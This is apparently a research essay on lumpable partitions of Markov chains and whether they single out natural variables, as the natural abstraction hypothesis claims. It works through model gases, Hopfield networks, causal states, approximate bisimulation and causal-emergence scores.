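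Rosas also tested the idea on Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is either on or off, and its probability of being on at the next step depends on a weighted sum of the neurons' current states. The weights are calculated from a list of patterns so that the network tends to settle into the stored pattern its current state most resembles. With the weights Rosas used, the sums depend only on how much the current state overlaps with each stored pattern. The current overlaps therefore predict future overlaps as accurately as the states of all the neurons would.

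The networks in the experiment had 20 by 20 neurons and stored 24 patterns, which were the letters G, J and R in four rotations each, plus their mirror images. Because of this choice of patterns, the eight rotations and reflections of a square are symmetries of the dynamics. A variable that ignores all of them records only which letter the network resembles, while one that ignores only rotations also records whether the letter is mirrored. Rosas used the values of such variables at various times during a run to predict their values 250 steps later, and did the same with randomly selected variables that had the same number of values. The predictions were substantially better for the variables based on symmetry.

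That is good evidence that the theory works in a fairly large system. But random variables are a weak baseline, since a grouping chosen at random will usually leave out information needed to predict its own future. The experiment also wasn't designed to choose among the symmetric variables. "Which letter" and "which letter, and whether it is mirrored" are both closed, and a person reading the output might want either.

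Symmetry is sufficient for lumpability but not necessary, as Rosas notes, so a search for symmetries can miss lumpable variables. In the four-state chain with blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4} whose lumped rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the microstates stay where they are with probabilities 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. A symmetry can exchange only microstates with the same probability of staying put, so it can't exchange 1 with 2 or 3 with 4, and the partition must be lumpable for some other reason. Random walks on networks can also have lumpable partitions that don't come from symmetries. A partition of a network's nodes is equitable if all nodes in a block have the same number of neighbours in each block. Equitable partitions are lumpable for a random walk on the network, and *Graph Disjointness with Applications to Reversible Markov Chains* (2026) notes that those arising from symmetries are only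 a special case.

### How lumpable partitions combine

There are two ways to combine different lumpable partitions of the same system. The *finest common coarsening* keeps only the distinctions that both partitions can express. In it, two microstates share a block if a series of steps connects them, with each step staying inside a block of one partition or the other. The *common refinement* keeps every distinction that either partition makes, so two microstates share a block only if they do so in both partitions.

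The finest common coarsening of two lumpable partitions is always lumpable. The proof looks at functions of the microstate instead of blocks. For a function f, let

(Pf)(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) f(y)

which is the expected value of f one step after the system is in x. Call f *blockwise* for a partition if it has the same value throughout each block.

A partition is lumpable exactly when Pf is blockwise for every blockwise f. If the partition is lumpable, all states in a block have the same probabilities of moving to each block, so Pf, the expected value of f after one step, is the same throughout the block. Conversely, suppose Pf is blockwise for every blockwise f, and let f be 1 on some block B and 0 elsewhere. Then (Pf)(x) is the probability of moving from x to B, and it is the same for every x in a given block. Since B can be any block, Kemeny and Snell's rule holds.

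The finest common coarsening of two lumpable partitions is also lumpable. If a function is blockwise for both partitions, its value can't change along a series of steps that each stay inside a block of one partition or the other. So the functions that are blockwise for both are exactly those that are blockwise for the finest common coarsening. If f is one of them, Pf is also blockwise for both partitions, because both are lumpable, and is therefore blockwise for the finest common coarsening.

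In the two-molecule gas, for instance, the number of molecules on the left merges LR with RL, and the sixth partition in the table merges LL with RR. Their finest common coarsening, which is also in the table, records whether the molecules share a chamber.

Suppose an observer insists on keeping a set of distinctions, called a seed partition. It follows that there is always a single coarsest lumpable partition that keeps them.

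The proof doesn't extend to the common refinement. A description that includes two variables has to predict them jointly, and the separate probabilities for each variable don't determine the probabilities for the pair. For example, a system might have two bits, U and V, and a hidden fair coin that is tossed again at every step. If the coin shows heads, the bits flip together with probability 0.1 and otherwise both stay the same. If it shows tails, each bit flips independently with probability 0.1.

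| Coin now | Both flip | Only U flips | Only V flips | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Tails | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

U and V each flip with probability 0.1 in either row, so the partition by U and the partition by V are both lumpable. But the chance that both bits flip is 0.10 or 0.01, depending on the coin, so microstates with the same values of U and V can have different probabilities for the next pair. The partition by the pair is therefore not lumpable. Knowing the coin would add about 0.12 bits to a forecast of the next pair but nothing to a forecast of either bit alone.

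The pair can be made lumpable with as little loss as possible in two equally good ways, by coarsening it to U or to V. It therefore has no single finest lumpable coarsening, whereas a seed partition always has a single coarsest lumpable refinement.

The common refinement of two lumpable partitions can fail to be lumpable even without a hidden coin. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup list the lumpable partitions of an eight-state chain from an article on community ecology. Ten of the chain's 4,140 partitions are lumpable, so lumpable partitions can outnumber the states. One has the blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Another has {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 6}, {7} and {8}. Their common refinement merges only states 5 and 6, and it isn't lumpable. With seven blocks, it would need seven independent eigenvectors that take equal values on states 5 and 6, but the chain has only six.

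These examples contradict a claim by Rosas and colleagues, made without a separate argument, that the causally closed coarse-grainings form a sublattice. (Causal closure is equivalent to informational closure in their framework.) Partitions, ordered from finer to coarser, form a *lattice* because any two have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening. A *sublattice* of this lattice must contain both of these for any two of its members. In the two-bit system, U and V are both closed, but their common refinement, the pair (U, V), is not, because the coin can't be inferred from the pair's own past.

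Lumpable partitions form a lattice, though not a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions. *An in-reachability based classification of invariant synchrony patterns* (2023) proves that a finite collection is a lattice if it has a finest member and any two members have a finest member above both. Lumpable partitions meet both conditions, and their finest member is the partition into single microstates.

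Mathematicians who study networks of identical coupled units had already found the same structure. They colour the units and call a colouring balanced if all units of the same colour receive the same number of inputs from each colour. When every unit has the same total number of inputs, dividing the input counts by that total gives a transition matrix, and the balanced colourings are exactly its lumpable partitions. *Reduced Lattices of Synchrony Subspaces and their Indices* (Kamei and Ruan, 2020) reports that the finest common coarsening of two balanced colourings is also balanced, but their coarsest common refinement may not be, so balanced colourings do not form a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions.

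The difference matters for anyone who hopes to build a picture of the world from separate natural variables. Two variables can each be lumpable while a description that uses both needs further detail to be lumpable. In the two-bit system, the coarsest lumpable description that includes both U and V must also include the coin, which makes it the full microstate.

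## What could single out one lumpable partition

A model gas of 40 molecules has over a trillion lumpable partitions, and lumpability doesn't rank them. Identifying natural variables therefore requires a second rule for choosing among the partitions. The main proposals start from what an observer can already distinguish, from the predictions that different histories support, or from what an experimenter can cause. Each can shorten the list, but each relies on a choice that the dynamics don't determine.

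### Refining a seed

A seed partition contains the distinctions that an observer insists on keeping, such as the readings of an instrument. A short procedure turns it into a lumpable partition:

1. For each microstate, add up the probabilities of moving into each current block.
2. If two microstates in the same block have different totals, put them in separate blocks.
3. Repeat with the new blocks until nothing splits.

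The procedure must stop, because every round but the last adds at least one block and there can't be more blocks than microstates. Once it stops, all microstates in a block have the same totals, so the partition is lumpable.

The result is also the unique coarsest lumpable partition that keeps the seed's distinctions. Let L be any lumpable partition that keeps them, so every block of L lies inside a block of the seed. Suppose that at the start of some round, every block of L lies inside a current block. Each current block is then a union of blocks of L. Two microstates in the same block of L have equal probabilities of moving to each block of L, so they also have equal total probabilities of moving to each current block, and the procedure doesn't separate them. Every block of L therefore still lies inside a single block after that round. The same holds after every later round, so L is at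 least as fine as the result.

One example is the Ehrenfest model with four molecules, 16 microstates and q = 1/2. The seed records only whether more than half of the molecules are in the left chamber.

| Molecules on the left | Microstates | In the seed's "more than half" block? | Probability of "more than half" at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | no | 0.25 |
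| 3 | 4 | yes | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The first round separates count 3 from count 4, and count 2 from counts 0 and 1. The second round separates 0 from 1, because a gas with one molecule on the left has a 0.375 probability of reaching a count of 2 in one step, while a gas with none can't. Nothing splits after that, so refining the partition from an instrument that shows only whether most molecules are on the left gives the full count.

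Other seeds lead to other places:

| Seed | Coarsest lumpable refinement | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Are more than half on the left? | Number on the left | 5 |
| Are exactly half on the left? | Size of the imbalance, ignoring which side is fuller | 3 |
| Is the number on the left even? | The seed itself | 2 |
| Where is molecule 3? | The seed itself | 2 |
| Are more than half on the left, and where is molecule 3? | Chamber of molecule 3 and number of others on the left | 8 |
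| Are the molecules in one particular arrangement? | Number of molecules out of place | 5 |

This case gives some support to the idea that observers converge. The five possible counts can be grouped into blocks in 52 ways, and each grouping could be the scale of some crude gauge. Forty-seven of the 52 lead to the full count. The exceptions are the gauge that never moves, the one that shows only parity, and three others that show something about the imbalance but not its direction. Observers with very different gauges would mostly end up with the same variable, provided their gauges respond only to the count.

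The last row of the table is more troubling. For any arrangement of the four molecules, such as 1 and 3 on the left and 2 and 4 on the right, the number of molecules out of place goes up and down with the same probabilities as the number on the left. The number on the left is itself one of these variables, because it counts the molecules out of place relative to the arrangement with everything on the right. With 40 molecules there are about 550 billion such variables. They all have the same transition matrix, so no rule based only on the lumped chain can single out the number on the left.

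The procedure is also fragile. If the four molecules moved at four slightly different rates, the seed "more than half" would lead all the way to the 16 microstates.

### Macrostates and the questions behind them

Shalizi and Moore rely on this kind of uniqueness when they define macrostates as the coarsest Markovian refinement of what an observer can measure. They conclude that macrostates are both subjective, because they depend on what we can observe, and objective, because they depend on the system's dynamics.

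One of their examples is a ferromagnet in a changing magnetic field. The material's response depends on past fields as well as the present one. Once the description includes the magnetisation, predicting the response no longer requires the past fields. The observers chose to start with the field, but the physics of the magnet determined what they had to add.

Only the partition is unique here, since there may be several ways to complete a set of variables. For an ideal gas, adding either temperature or number of molecules to pressure and volume gives the same macrostates.

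The thesis explains how several levels of description can all be sound. An observer who starts with local densities in a fluid will arrive at hydrodynamics, and one who starts with system-wide totals will arrive at thermodynamics. Neither description is more objective. Shalizi and Moore accept that, as a consequence, "Nature has no preferred questions", although every question has a definite answer.

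The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires many questions to lead to the same few answers. Otherwise, observers who ask different questions will not agree. The 47 gauges are an encouraging case. But someone who asks about molecule 3 gets an answer about molecule 3, and the theory gives no reason to consider that a worse question.

### Grouping histories into causal states

A second approach starts from predictions. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

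P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

Causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all their information about the future. They follow a Markov chain, even when the original process has a long memory. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and their transitions, each labelled with the observation that accompanies it.

Someone watching the four-molecule gas through the majority gauge knows that exactly three molecules are on the left when the reading changes from "no majority" to "majority". The probability of losing the majority at the next step is then 0.375. If the reading is still "majority" after that step, a fourth molecule may have moved to the left, so the probability falls to 0.30. After another step with a majority it is 0.27, and it continues to fall towards 0.25. The causal states record the present reading and how long ago it last changed,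 so there are infinitely many of them, although the gas has only 16 microstates.

Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates coincide with causal states, but the two differ in this example. They treat each causal state as a region in the space of microstates. That works if each microstate has only one possible past, as in reversible deterministic mechanics. In the Ehrenfest model, which is random, the microstate with molecules 1, 2 and 3 on the left can occur just after the majority appeared or fifty steps later, so it doesn't belong to any one causal state.

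The two constructions can give opposite answers. In the coin-toss chain, where each microstate records the current toss and the next one, the observer sees only a series of fair coin flips. All histories give the same predictions, so there is a single causal state. But refining the same observations until they are lumpable leads to the full microstate.

Causal states can also drop distinctions that a seed would keep. Shalizi and Moore mention nematic liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends. An instrument that recorded which way each rod "points" would add only noise, and grouping the opposite readings together would lose no predictive power. The time between observations matters too. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, past readings don't help predict later ones, so the causal states drop every distinction.

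### What epsilon-machines remove

Rosas and colleagues' Theorem 3 connects causal states with lumpability for stationary processes, including those with memory. It has a weak and a strong version. The weak version concerns computationally closed macrovariables, whose own causal states are a coarse-graining of the microscopic process's causal states. If a macrovariable is computationally closed, the microscopic causal states are weakly lumpable, and any weakly lumpable grouping of those states gives a computationally closed macrovariable.

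The strong version also assumes that the chain of causal states is irreducible and aperiodic. If a function of the present microstate is informationally closed, its causal states give a strongly lumpable grouping of the microscopic causal states. Conversely, every strongly lumpable grouping of the microscopic causal states is informationally closed. One can therefore search for closed variables in a process that isn't itself a Markov chain by applying the usual algorithms to its causal states.

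They propose using the strongly lumpable groupings of the epsilon-machine, instead of all closed partitions of the microstates, as the map of a system's levels. Suppose a system consists of a bit that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and a coin that is tossed afresh each time. Of the 15 partitions of its four microstates, seven are lumpable:

- nothing
- the bit
- the coin
- whether the bit and the coin match
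- the bit, plus the coin when the bit is 0
- the bit, plus the coin when the bit is 1
- everything

The coin carries no information about the future, so the system has only two causal states, one for each value of the bit. These states have two lumpable groupings, one that keeps the bit and one that discards it, which rules out the other five partitions.

Two perfect copies of the same process also stop counting as separate levels, because either copy determines the causal state.

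However, using causal states does not rule out the partition by a tagged molecule's chamber. In a gas of 40 molecules, no two microstates give the same predictions, so each microstate is its own causal state and all of the gas's lumpable partitions remain. Comparing macrovariables by their own epsilon-machines removes only one of the 1.1 trillion parities, that of all 40 molecules at q = 1/2. The tagged molecule's partition remains because the molecule's present chamber helps to predict its next one.

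The epsilon-machine also doesn't distinguish the number on the left from the number out of place, because the machines for both variables have the same diagram. If matching diagrams were enough to make two variables equivalent, the number on the left would be equivalent to 550 billion variables that no gauge measures. Rosas and colleagues want to map a system's whole hierarchy rather than choose one level. Removing noise and copies is progress for that purpose, but it leaves too many variables for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

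### Choosing an effect

Another way to shorten the list is to ask which differences affect something else. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) consider an input that an experimenter can set and an output that follows. Two inputs belong to the same class if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every output. Two outputs belong to the same class if every input setting makes one as likely as the other. Together, these classes form the *fundamental causal partition*, the coarsest description that keeps all the information about the input's effect on the output.

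They tested the idea on a simulated neuroscience experiment. The inputs were 10,000 noisy images with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The outputs were recordings of 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other neurons did not respond to the images but synchronised in half of the trials.

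The algorithm had no list of features, and the neurons were in shuffled order, but it still recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response: pulse, rhythm, both or neither. Grouping the recordings by similarity alone would have split each kind of response in two, because the irrelevant neurons produced such a conspicuous pattern.

Interventions matter because a hidden common cause can make an input and an output vary together when neither affects the other. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional coincidences, the causal partition either matches the partition obtained from passive observation or merges some of its classes. A researcher can therefore find the observational classes first, then use fewer experiments to determine which, if any, to merge.

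The seed procedure is closely related. Suppose the input is the arrangement of four molecules and the output is whether more than half are on the left one step later. With q = 1/2, the input classes are {0, 1}, {2}, {3} and {4} molecules on the left. These classes are enough to predict the next reading, but they aren't lumpable, because lumpability requires the same classes to serve as both input and output. If we take these four classes as the output and repeat the analysis, the inputs separate into the five counts.

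Grouping states by their effect on something outside the system can exclude variables that lumpability allows. Suppose the left chamber has a piston and every molecule in the chamber pushes on it equally. Then arrangements with the same number of molecules in that chamber have the same effect on the piston, and the parity of 17 scattered molecules is irrelevant. This resembles Wentworth's idea of information that matters far away. But the partition depends on the chosen input and output, so an experimenter who chooses the position of molecule 3 as the output will again track molecule 3.

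### Whether sensors and goals decide

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put this problem to Wentworth directly. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared about the position of one particular particle would learn essentially nothing about it from the pressure. Whether pressure is a good summary therefore depends on the purpose.

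Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose which macrostates to track, because their instruments have limited precision. A gas is also chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements of all its particles, even an observer who cares about just one of them can't predict where it will be much later any better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow, and so has no better variable to track.

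This argument is persuasive for a real gas, but it relies on a fact about physics that lumpability doesn't capture. In the Ehrenfest model, the expected position of a tagged molecule decays toward an even split between the chambers at the same rate as the imbalance in the count. An observer who cares about that molecule should track it, because the count predicts its position less well. The argument also wouldn't cover a visible grain of dust, which observers can follow without measuring every molecule around it.

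Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an observer's sensors, and Wentworth agreed. They then disagreed about whether this matters in practice. An AI system might develop a goal involving some molecular pattern, and its concepts might change to suit that goal. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning condition is revealed late, players benefit from gathering information and building tools that will help whatever the condition is. Similarly, a capable agent would learn many abstractions and be able to pick up others as needed. For instance, people can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera.

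Soto thought it reasonable to expect convergence among such agents, but wanted quantitative arguments for it. The seed procedure suggests how such an argument might go. As agents acquire more instruments, their seeds become finer, and so do the coarsest lumpable refinements of those seeds. Two agents who could measure everything would have the same partition, but it would separate every microstate. Better sensors can therefore bring agents into agreement without giving them a useful macrovariable.

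A commenter on the conversation thought that Soto had conceded too much, because the world doesn't permit every description equally well, even if our descriptions depend on our senses. The commenter's example, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was the "centre point of America", with half the population on either side. Anyone can define it, but it explains little, whereas almost any mind that modelled the world would arrive at pressure. Soto answered that the world shapes our concepts but doesn't guarantee a single set of them. Calling a variable natural because it helps to control other things also assumes that one already cares about those things.

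Lumpability supports both sides to some extent. It makes precise one way the world limits our descriptions, because the dynamics determine for which partitions the current block is enough to predict the probabilities of the next. A population's centre point would probably fail this test, since its next move depends on where people are being born and moving house. But many partitions pass, and the dynamics don't determine which of them anyone should care about.

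*Abstractions are not Natural* extends the argument about goals with a game on a 6-by-6 pixel grid. Two players see the same pixels and have the same memory limits. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the inner square black. The first player will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

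In his reply, Wentworth said that differences of this sort could count against the hypothesis. He allowed that agents in different environments could learn different abstractions, but said that a failure to converge under different goals or constraints would be a classic way to falsify the hypothesis. He added that this holds only if the goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the agents actually acquire them. Weaker agents might each use only part of the natural set.

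The pixel game is a poor test by that standard, since each goal calls for one fixed routine. The pixels also never change unless the players change them, so every partition of the pixel patterns is lumpable, and lumpability gives no reason to prefer halves to rims. A better test would give players different goals in a world where only a few coarse partitions were lumpable.

### The choice of variables

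Even observers with the same sensors and goals can describe a system in different coordinates. *Natural Abstractions*, the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, gives the example of two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position determines the sign of the other, so the two positions contain redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and those variables don't have this redundancy. Wentworth's definitions of abstraction start from a division into variables, so they can give different results for the same system depending on which variables are chosen.

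Wentworth answered that space already supplies the right division. Physical interactions are local, and an agent's senses also receive information from local patches of the world, so it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches. We can still choose how to describe the contents of each patch, but he argued that this choice doesn't affect the resulting abstractions. The physicist who had raised the subject of predictability, very likely Riedel, added that several researchers who study branches of the quantum wavefunction also use spatial locality to fix their variables.

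One critic remained sceptical. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which seems reasonable even though it isn't local. Many small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can also combine into one that involves the whole system. A rule that permits all local changes therefore needs a way to stop them from combining in this way.

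Lumpability avoids the original objection. Changing from two positions to a centre and a distance relabels the microstates but doesn't change the transition probabilities between them, so the lumpable partitions stay the same. But the definition of lumpability contains no information about space, so it can't distinguish the number of molecules on the left from the number out of place by locality.

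Locality can still help by limiting the seeds. A gauge in the left chamber responds to whichever molecules are there, so its readings depend on the count, and refining them will usually lead to the full count. Measuring how many molecules are out of place would require identifying all 40 and checking each one against a list. Locality therefore gives a reason to prefer the count to its 550 billion counterparts. It doesn't exclude the partition that tracks one tagged molecule, because an instrument that follows one grain of dust is as local as a pressure gauge.

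## Approximate lumpability and the loss of a unique answer

Take a gauge that shows whether most molecules are in the left chamber. The coarsest lumpable partition that preserves its reading is the full count of molecules on the left, but only if all the molecules move at exactly the same rate. Suppose that in a gas of 40 molecules, 20 are slow and move with probability 0.49 when picked, and 20 are fast and move with probability 0.51. The number on the left is then no longer lumpable, and the coarsest lumpable partition that preserves it has 441 blocks instead of 41, because it has to count fast and slow molecules separately.

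No physicist would stop using the count because of a difference this small. Researchers also rarely know transition probabilities exactly. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, point out that these probabilities usually come from experiments, so two states that look equivalent may not be. A test of naturalness for real systems therefore needs a tolerance.

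### Closure error and how it builds up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the differences between the individual probabilities, ignoring signs. The *closure error* of a partition is the largest such distance between the next-block probabilities of two microstates in the same block:

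ε = max ½ Σ_B |P(i→B) − P(i′→B)|

Here i and i′ are any two microstates in the same block, and the sum runs over all blocks B. The closure error is zero exactly when the partition is lumpable.

In the two-speed gas, the worst case has 20 molecules on each side. If the fast ones are all on the left, the count falls with probability 0.255 and rises with probability 0.245. If the slow ones are all on the left, the two probabilities swap. The count stays the same with probability 0.5 in both cases, so the closure error is 0.01.

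Closure error measures the worst pair of microstates, so it can be large even when little information is lost on average. In the altered four-state chain, states 1 and 2 lead to block B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the closure error is 0.1. Yet knowing the microstate adds less than a hundredth of a bit to the forecast on average.

To see how errors add up, suppose a forecaster uses a lumped matrix Q, in which each block's row is an average of the rows of its microstates. Let e_k be the total variation distance between the forecast for the block after k steps and the true probabilities. Another step applies Q to the existing error, which can't enlarge it. It also adds a new error of at most ε, because the row for a block lies within ε of the row for each of its microstates. If the forecast starts out correct, then

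e_k ≤ kε

In *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, Michel and Siegle (2024) prove a bound of the same form for forecasts mapped from the blocks back to the microstates.

Many chains do better than this because they forget their past. Let r be the largest total variation distance between two rows of Q. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most r before adding the new one, so

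e_k ≤ ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) ≤ ε/(1 − r)

whenever r is below 1. The lumped four-state chain has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), which gives r = 0.7. If a slight disturbance left r unchanged and produced a closure error of 0.01, the forecast would never be off by more than about 0.033, however far ahead it looked. The simpler bound already allows 0.10 after ten steps.

Errors in forecasts of whole histories have no such ceiling. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probability of any set of k-step histories can differ between two similar starting states by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.096 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred, and some chains reach it exactly. The difference can keep growing even if the chain forgets its starting state, because a history includes every step.

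A small closure error also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour in the long run. Fatmi and colleagues compare a coin that always lands heads with one that lands tails with some tiny probability ε. The two coins differ by only ε at each toss, but if they are tossed forever, the probability of ever seeing tails is zero for the first and one for the second, however small ε is.

The forecast error is much smaller for the two-speed gas. If a forecaster treats every molecule as moving with probability 0.5, the forecast of the average count is never off by more than about 0.15 of a molecule. The error peaks after about 40 steps and then fades.

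### Two coarsest answers from one seed

In the exact case, a seed partition always has a single coarsest lumpable refinement, but allowing a tolerance removes this guarantee. Suppose states a, b and c each lead to one of two final states, H or L, and the seed partition places H and L each in a block of its own.

| State | Probability of H | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.45 |
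| c | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, states a and b can share a block, and so can b and c, but all three can't because a and c differ by 0.10. This leaves two coarsest partitions, one with the block {a, b} and one with {b, c}. Neither refines the other, and their finest common coarsening exceeds the tolerance because it puts all three states in one block.

The exact case avoids this because equality is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), while being within 0.05 of each other is not. With 101 such states, whose probabilities of H run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at least 17 blocks are needed. There are 17 ways to divide the states into 17 blocks, and the dynamics give no reason to prefer any of them.

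Computer scientists have studied this problem as approximate bisimulation. They give each state of a Markov chain an observable label, so the labels act as a seed. Two states are *bisimilar* if they share a block of the coarsest lumpable partition that respects the labels. Spork and colleagues define several approximate versions, one of which amounts to a partition with closure error at most ε. They use a three-state example like the one above to show that there may be no single largest relation of this kind.

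They also describe a way to keep uniqueness by giving up blocks. One can instead record which pairs of states are similar, and there is always a unique largest relation that does this consistently. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of states. But a sequence of similar pairs can link states that behave completely differently, so the relation doesn't define a macrovariable. With blocks, deciding whether some partition within the tolerance matches two given Markov chains is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although checking a proposed partition is easy.

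The order in which an algorithm merges states can greatly affect the error of the resulting chain. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) gives an example in which state 3 is similar to both state 1 and state 2. Merging state 3 with state 2 gives a smaller chain with error ε, while merging it with state 1 gives one with error at least 1/4 + ε.

Spork and colleagues found that merging two states that behave identically can break an approximate match between chains, even though the merger loses nothing. In their example, the full chain approximately matches a second chain, but the merged chain does not, because every approximate match puts the two identical states in different blocks. Two observers could therefore disagree about what is approximately equivalent just because one of them had already merged the identical states. That weakens the claim that lumpability doesn't depend on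 the observer.

### Robust equivalence

Robust bisimilarity allows for uncertain probabilities and still gives a single partition, because it is an equivalence relation. Fatmi and colleagues call two states *robustly bisimilar* if two copies of the system, one started in each state, can be coordinated so that their labels always match and they eventually reach the same microstate, while each copy follows its own correct probabilities. They give an efficient algorithm for computing this relation and show that robustly bisimilar states continue to behave similarly under any sufficiently small change to the transition probabilities. Fatmi and Kiefer (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, prove the converse, so the definition captures exactly this kind of stability.

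The count passes this test in the gas with equal rates. If two copies of the gas start with the same number of molecules on the left, we can match their moves so that whenever a left-hand molecule moves in one copy, a left-hand molecule moves in the other, and likewise for the right. Where the arrangements differ, we can pair the molecules so that each move removes some of the difference, until the copies are identical. This gives the count some support because it explains why small differences between molecules do little harm. However, a similar pairing works for the parity of any 17 molecules if q is strictly between 0 and 1. The test also applies only to systems close to an exactly lumpable one.

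Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, consider the stricter requirement that states stay exactly bisimilar under any change to the probabilities of existing transitions. This also gives a unique partition, which the usual refinement procedure can find. But two different states can then share a block only if both are certain to move to the same block next. The count fails this requirement because it can go up or down.

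### Why closure needs a second term

Minimising closure error alone does not avoid the need to choose a tolerance, because putting every microstate in one block always gives an error of zero. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, raise the same objection to consistency tests in general. A seed rules out the single block, but the partition into single microstates also has an error of zero. A useful score therefore needs a second term that rewards information or penalises complexity.

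An obvious reward is retained predictive information, the mutual information between a macrovariable's present and next values. On its own, it favours the microstate, because merging states can only lose information. One can balance it with a price λ for each bit needed to store the variable:

score = I(Z now; Z next) − λH(Z)

The table compares four partitions of the states of a row of three light bulbs. All four are exactly lumpable, so closure error can't distinguish them. The last two columns give their scores from the theory of causal emergence.

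| Partition | Bits stored | Bits predicted | Causal score | With size term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Odd or even number on | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number on | 1.81 | 1.12 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Microstate | 3 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 1.42 |

Of these four, the microstate scores best when λ is below about 0.21, odd-or-even scores best between there and 1, and the single block scores best above 1. The number of bulbs that are on never scores best. The count in the gas of 40 molecules with q = 1/2 never does either, because it predicts about 2.2 bits for 3.7 bits stored, while the microstate predicts 36.3 bits for 40, a better ratio. Most molecules don't move in any given step, so a score based on self-prediction favors keeping track of them all.

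Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, avoid this by aiming to predict a chosen observable. For a flock of birds, this might be the position of the flock's centre instead of each bird's position. They minimise the sum of the prediction error, the computation needed to make the predictions, and the measurement needed to start. Another function sets the weight of each future time. The compressed description often follows a Markov chain, but they don't require it to.

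This objective favors variables that take little computation and are accurate enough for a purpose. If the observable is the number on the left, the parity of 17 molecules is useless and tracking the positions of individual molecules takes unnecessary computation. The weights still affect the result. In the two-speed gas, counting fast and slow molecules separately would remove an error of at most 0.15 of a molecule but add 400 states. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily the objective penalizes each extra state. The result also depends on the weight given to future times, since the temperature profile of the heated metal bar is worth tracking for a forecast of the next minute but not of the next day. Wolpert and colleagues leave these choices to the scientist, which is reasonable for their purposes but makes the result depend on the observer.

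Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, takes neither observables nor costs as a starting point. He argues that checking lumpability or closure identifies valid descriptions but doesn't measure what they contribute to a system's causal workings. His score has two parts. *Determinism* is high if each state has a nearly certain effect, and *specificity* is high if different states have different effects. For a description with n states,

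score = determinism + specificity − 1 = [H(effects) − H(effects | causes)] / log₂ n

where every state counts as an equally likely cause.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, show that arbitrary groupings can score poorly. In one six-state system, the microstates score 0.63, a grouping into well-chosen pairs scores 0.84, and a generic grouping with the same number of blocks scores 0.13. Their method keeps every partition that scores higher than all the finer ones below it, so it usually returns several levels. They can also build systems in which the method keeps exactly one macroscopic level out of 877 possible partitions.

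But for the light bulbs, odd-or-even scores highest, with a perfect 1, because it alternates every second. Hoel allows scientists who want a single, more detailed level to multiply the score by log₂ n, which puts the microstate first. The number of bulbs comes second both times.

In the gas of 40 molecules with q = 1/2, the microstate scores 0.91 and the count only 0.75, so the count wouldn't qualify as an emergent level. The microstate scores highly because a single step changes very little. If the microscopic dynamics were deterministic and reversible, as in classical mechanics, the microstate would score 1 and no macrovariable could score higher. Hoel accepts this but argues that most scientific models contain noise or common causes. Even so, a test of naturalness that can reject the count in a simple gas has a serious problem.

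Different scores, and different weights within a score, therefore give different macrovariables. Liu and Zhang add that the best partition need not be unique even when the score and constraints are fixed.

### Stability across tolerances and time scales

The three-state example may make matters look worse than they usually are, because its probabilities are evenly spaced. Suppose instead that four states lead to H with probabilities 0.50, 0.51, 0.80 and 0.81. At every tolerance from 0.01 to just below 0.29, the only coarsest partition groups the first two states together and the last two together. Observers could disagree about the right tolerance by a factor of more than 20 and still use the same variable. This stability seems to be evidence of naturalness, since the agreement comes from a gap in the system's probabilities and not from anyone's choice of tolerance.

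The count in the two-speed gas is stable in this way. We can start again with the gauge that shows whether more than half of the molecules are on the left.

1. With exactly 20 on the left, the chance of a majority at the next step is at least 0.245. With fewer, it is zero. At any tolerance below 0.245, arrangements with a count of 20 can't share a block with lower counts.
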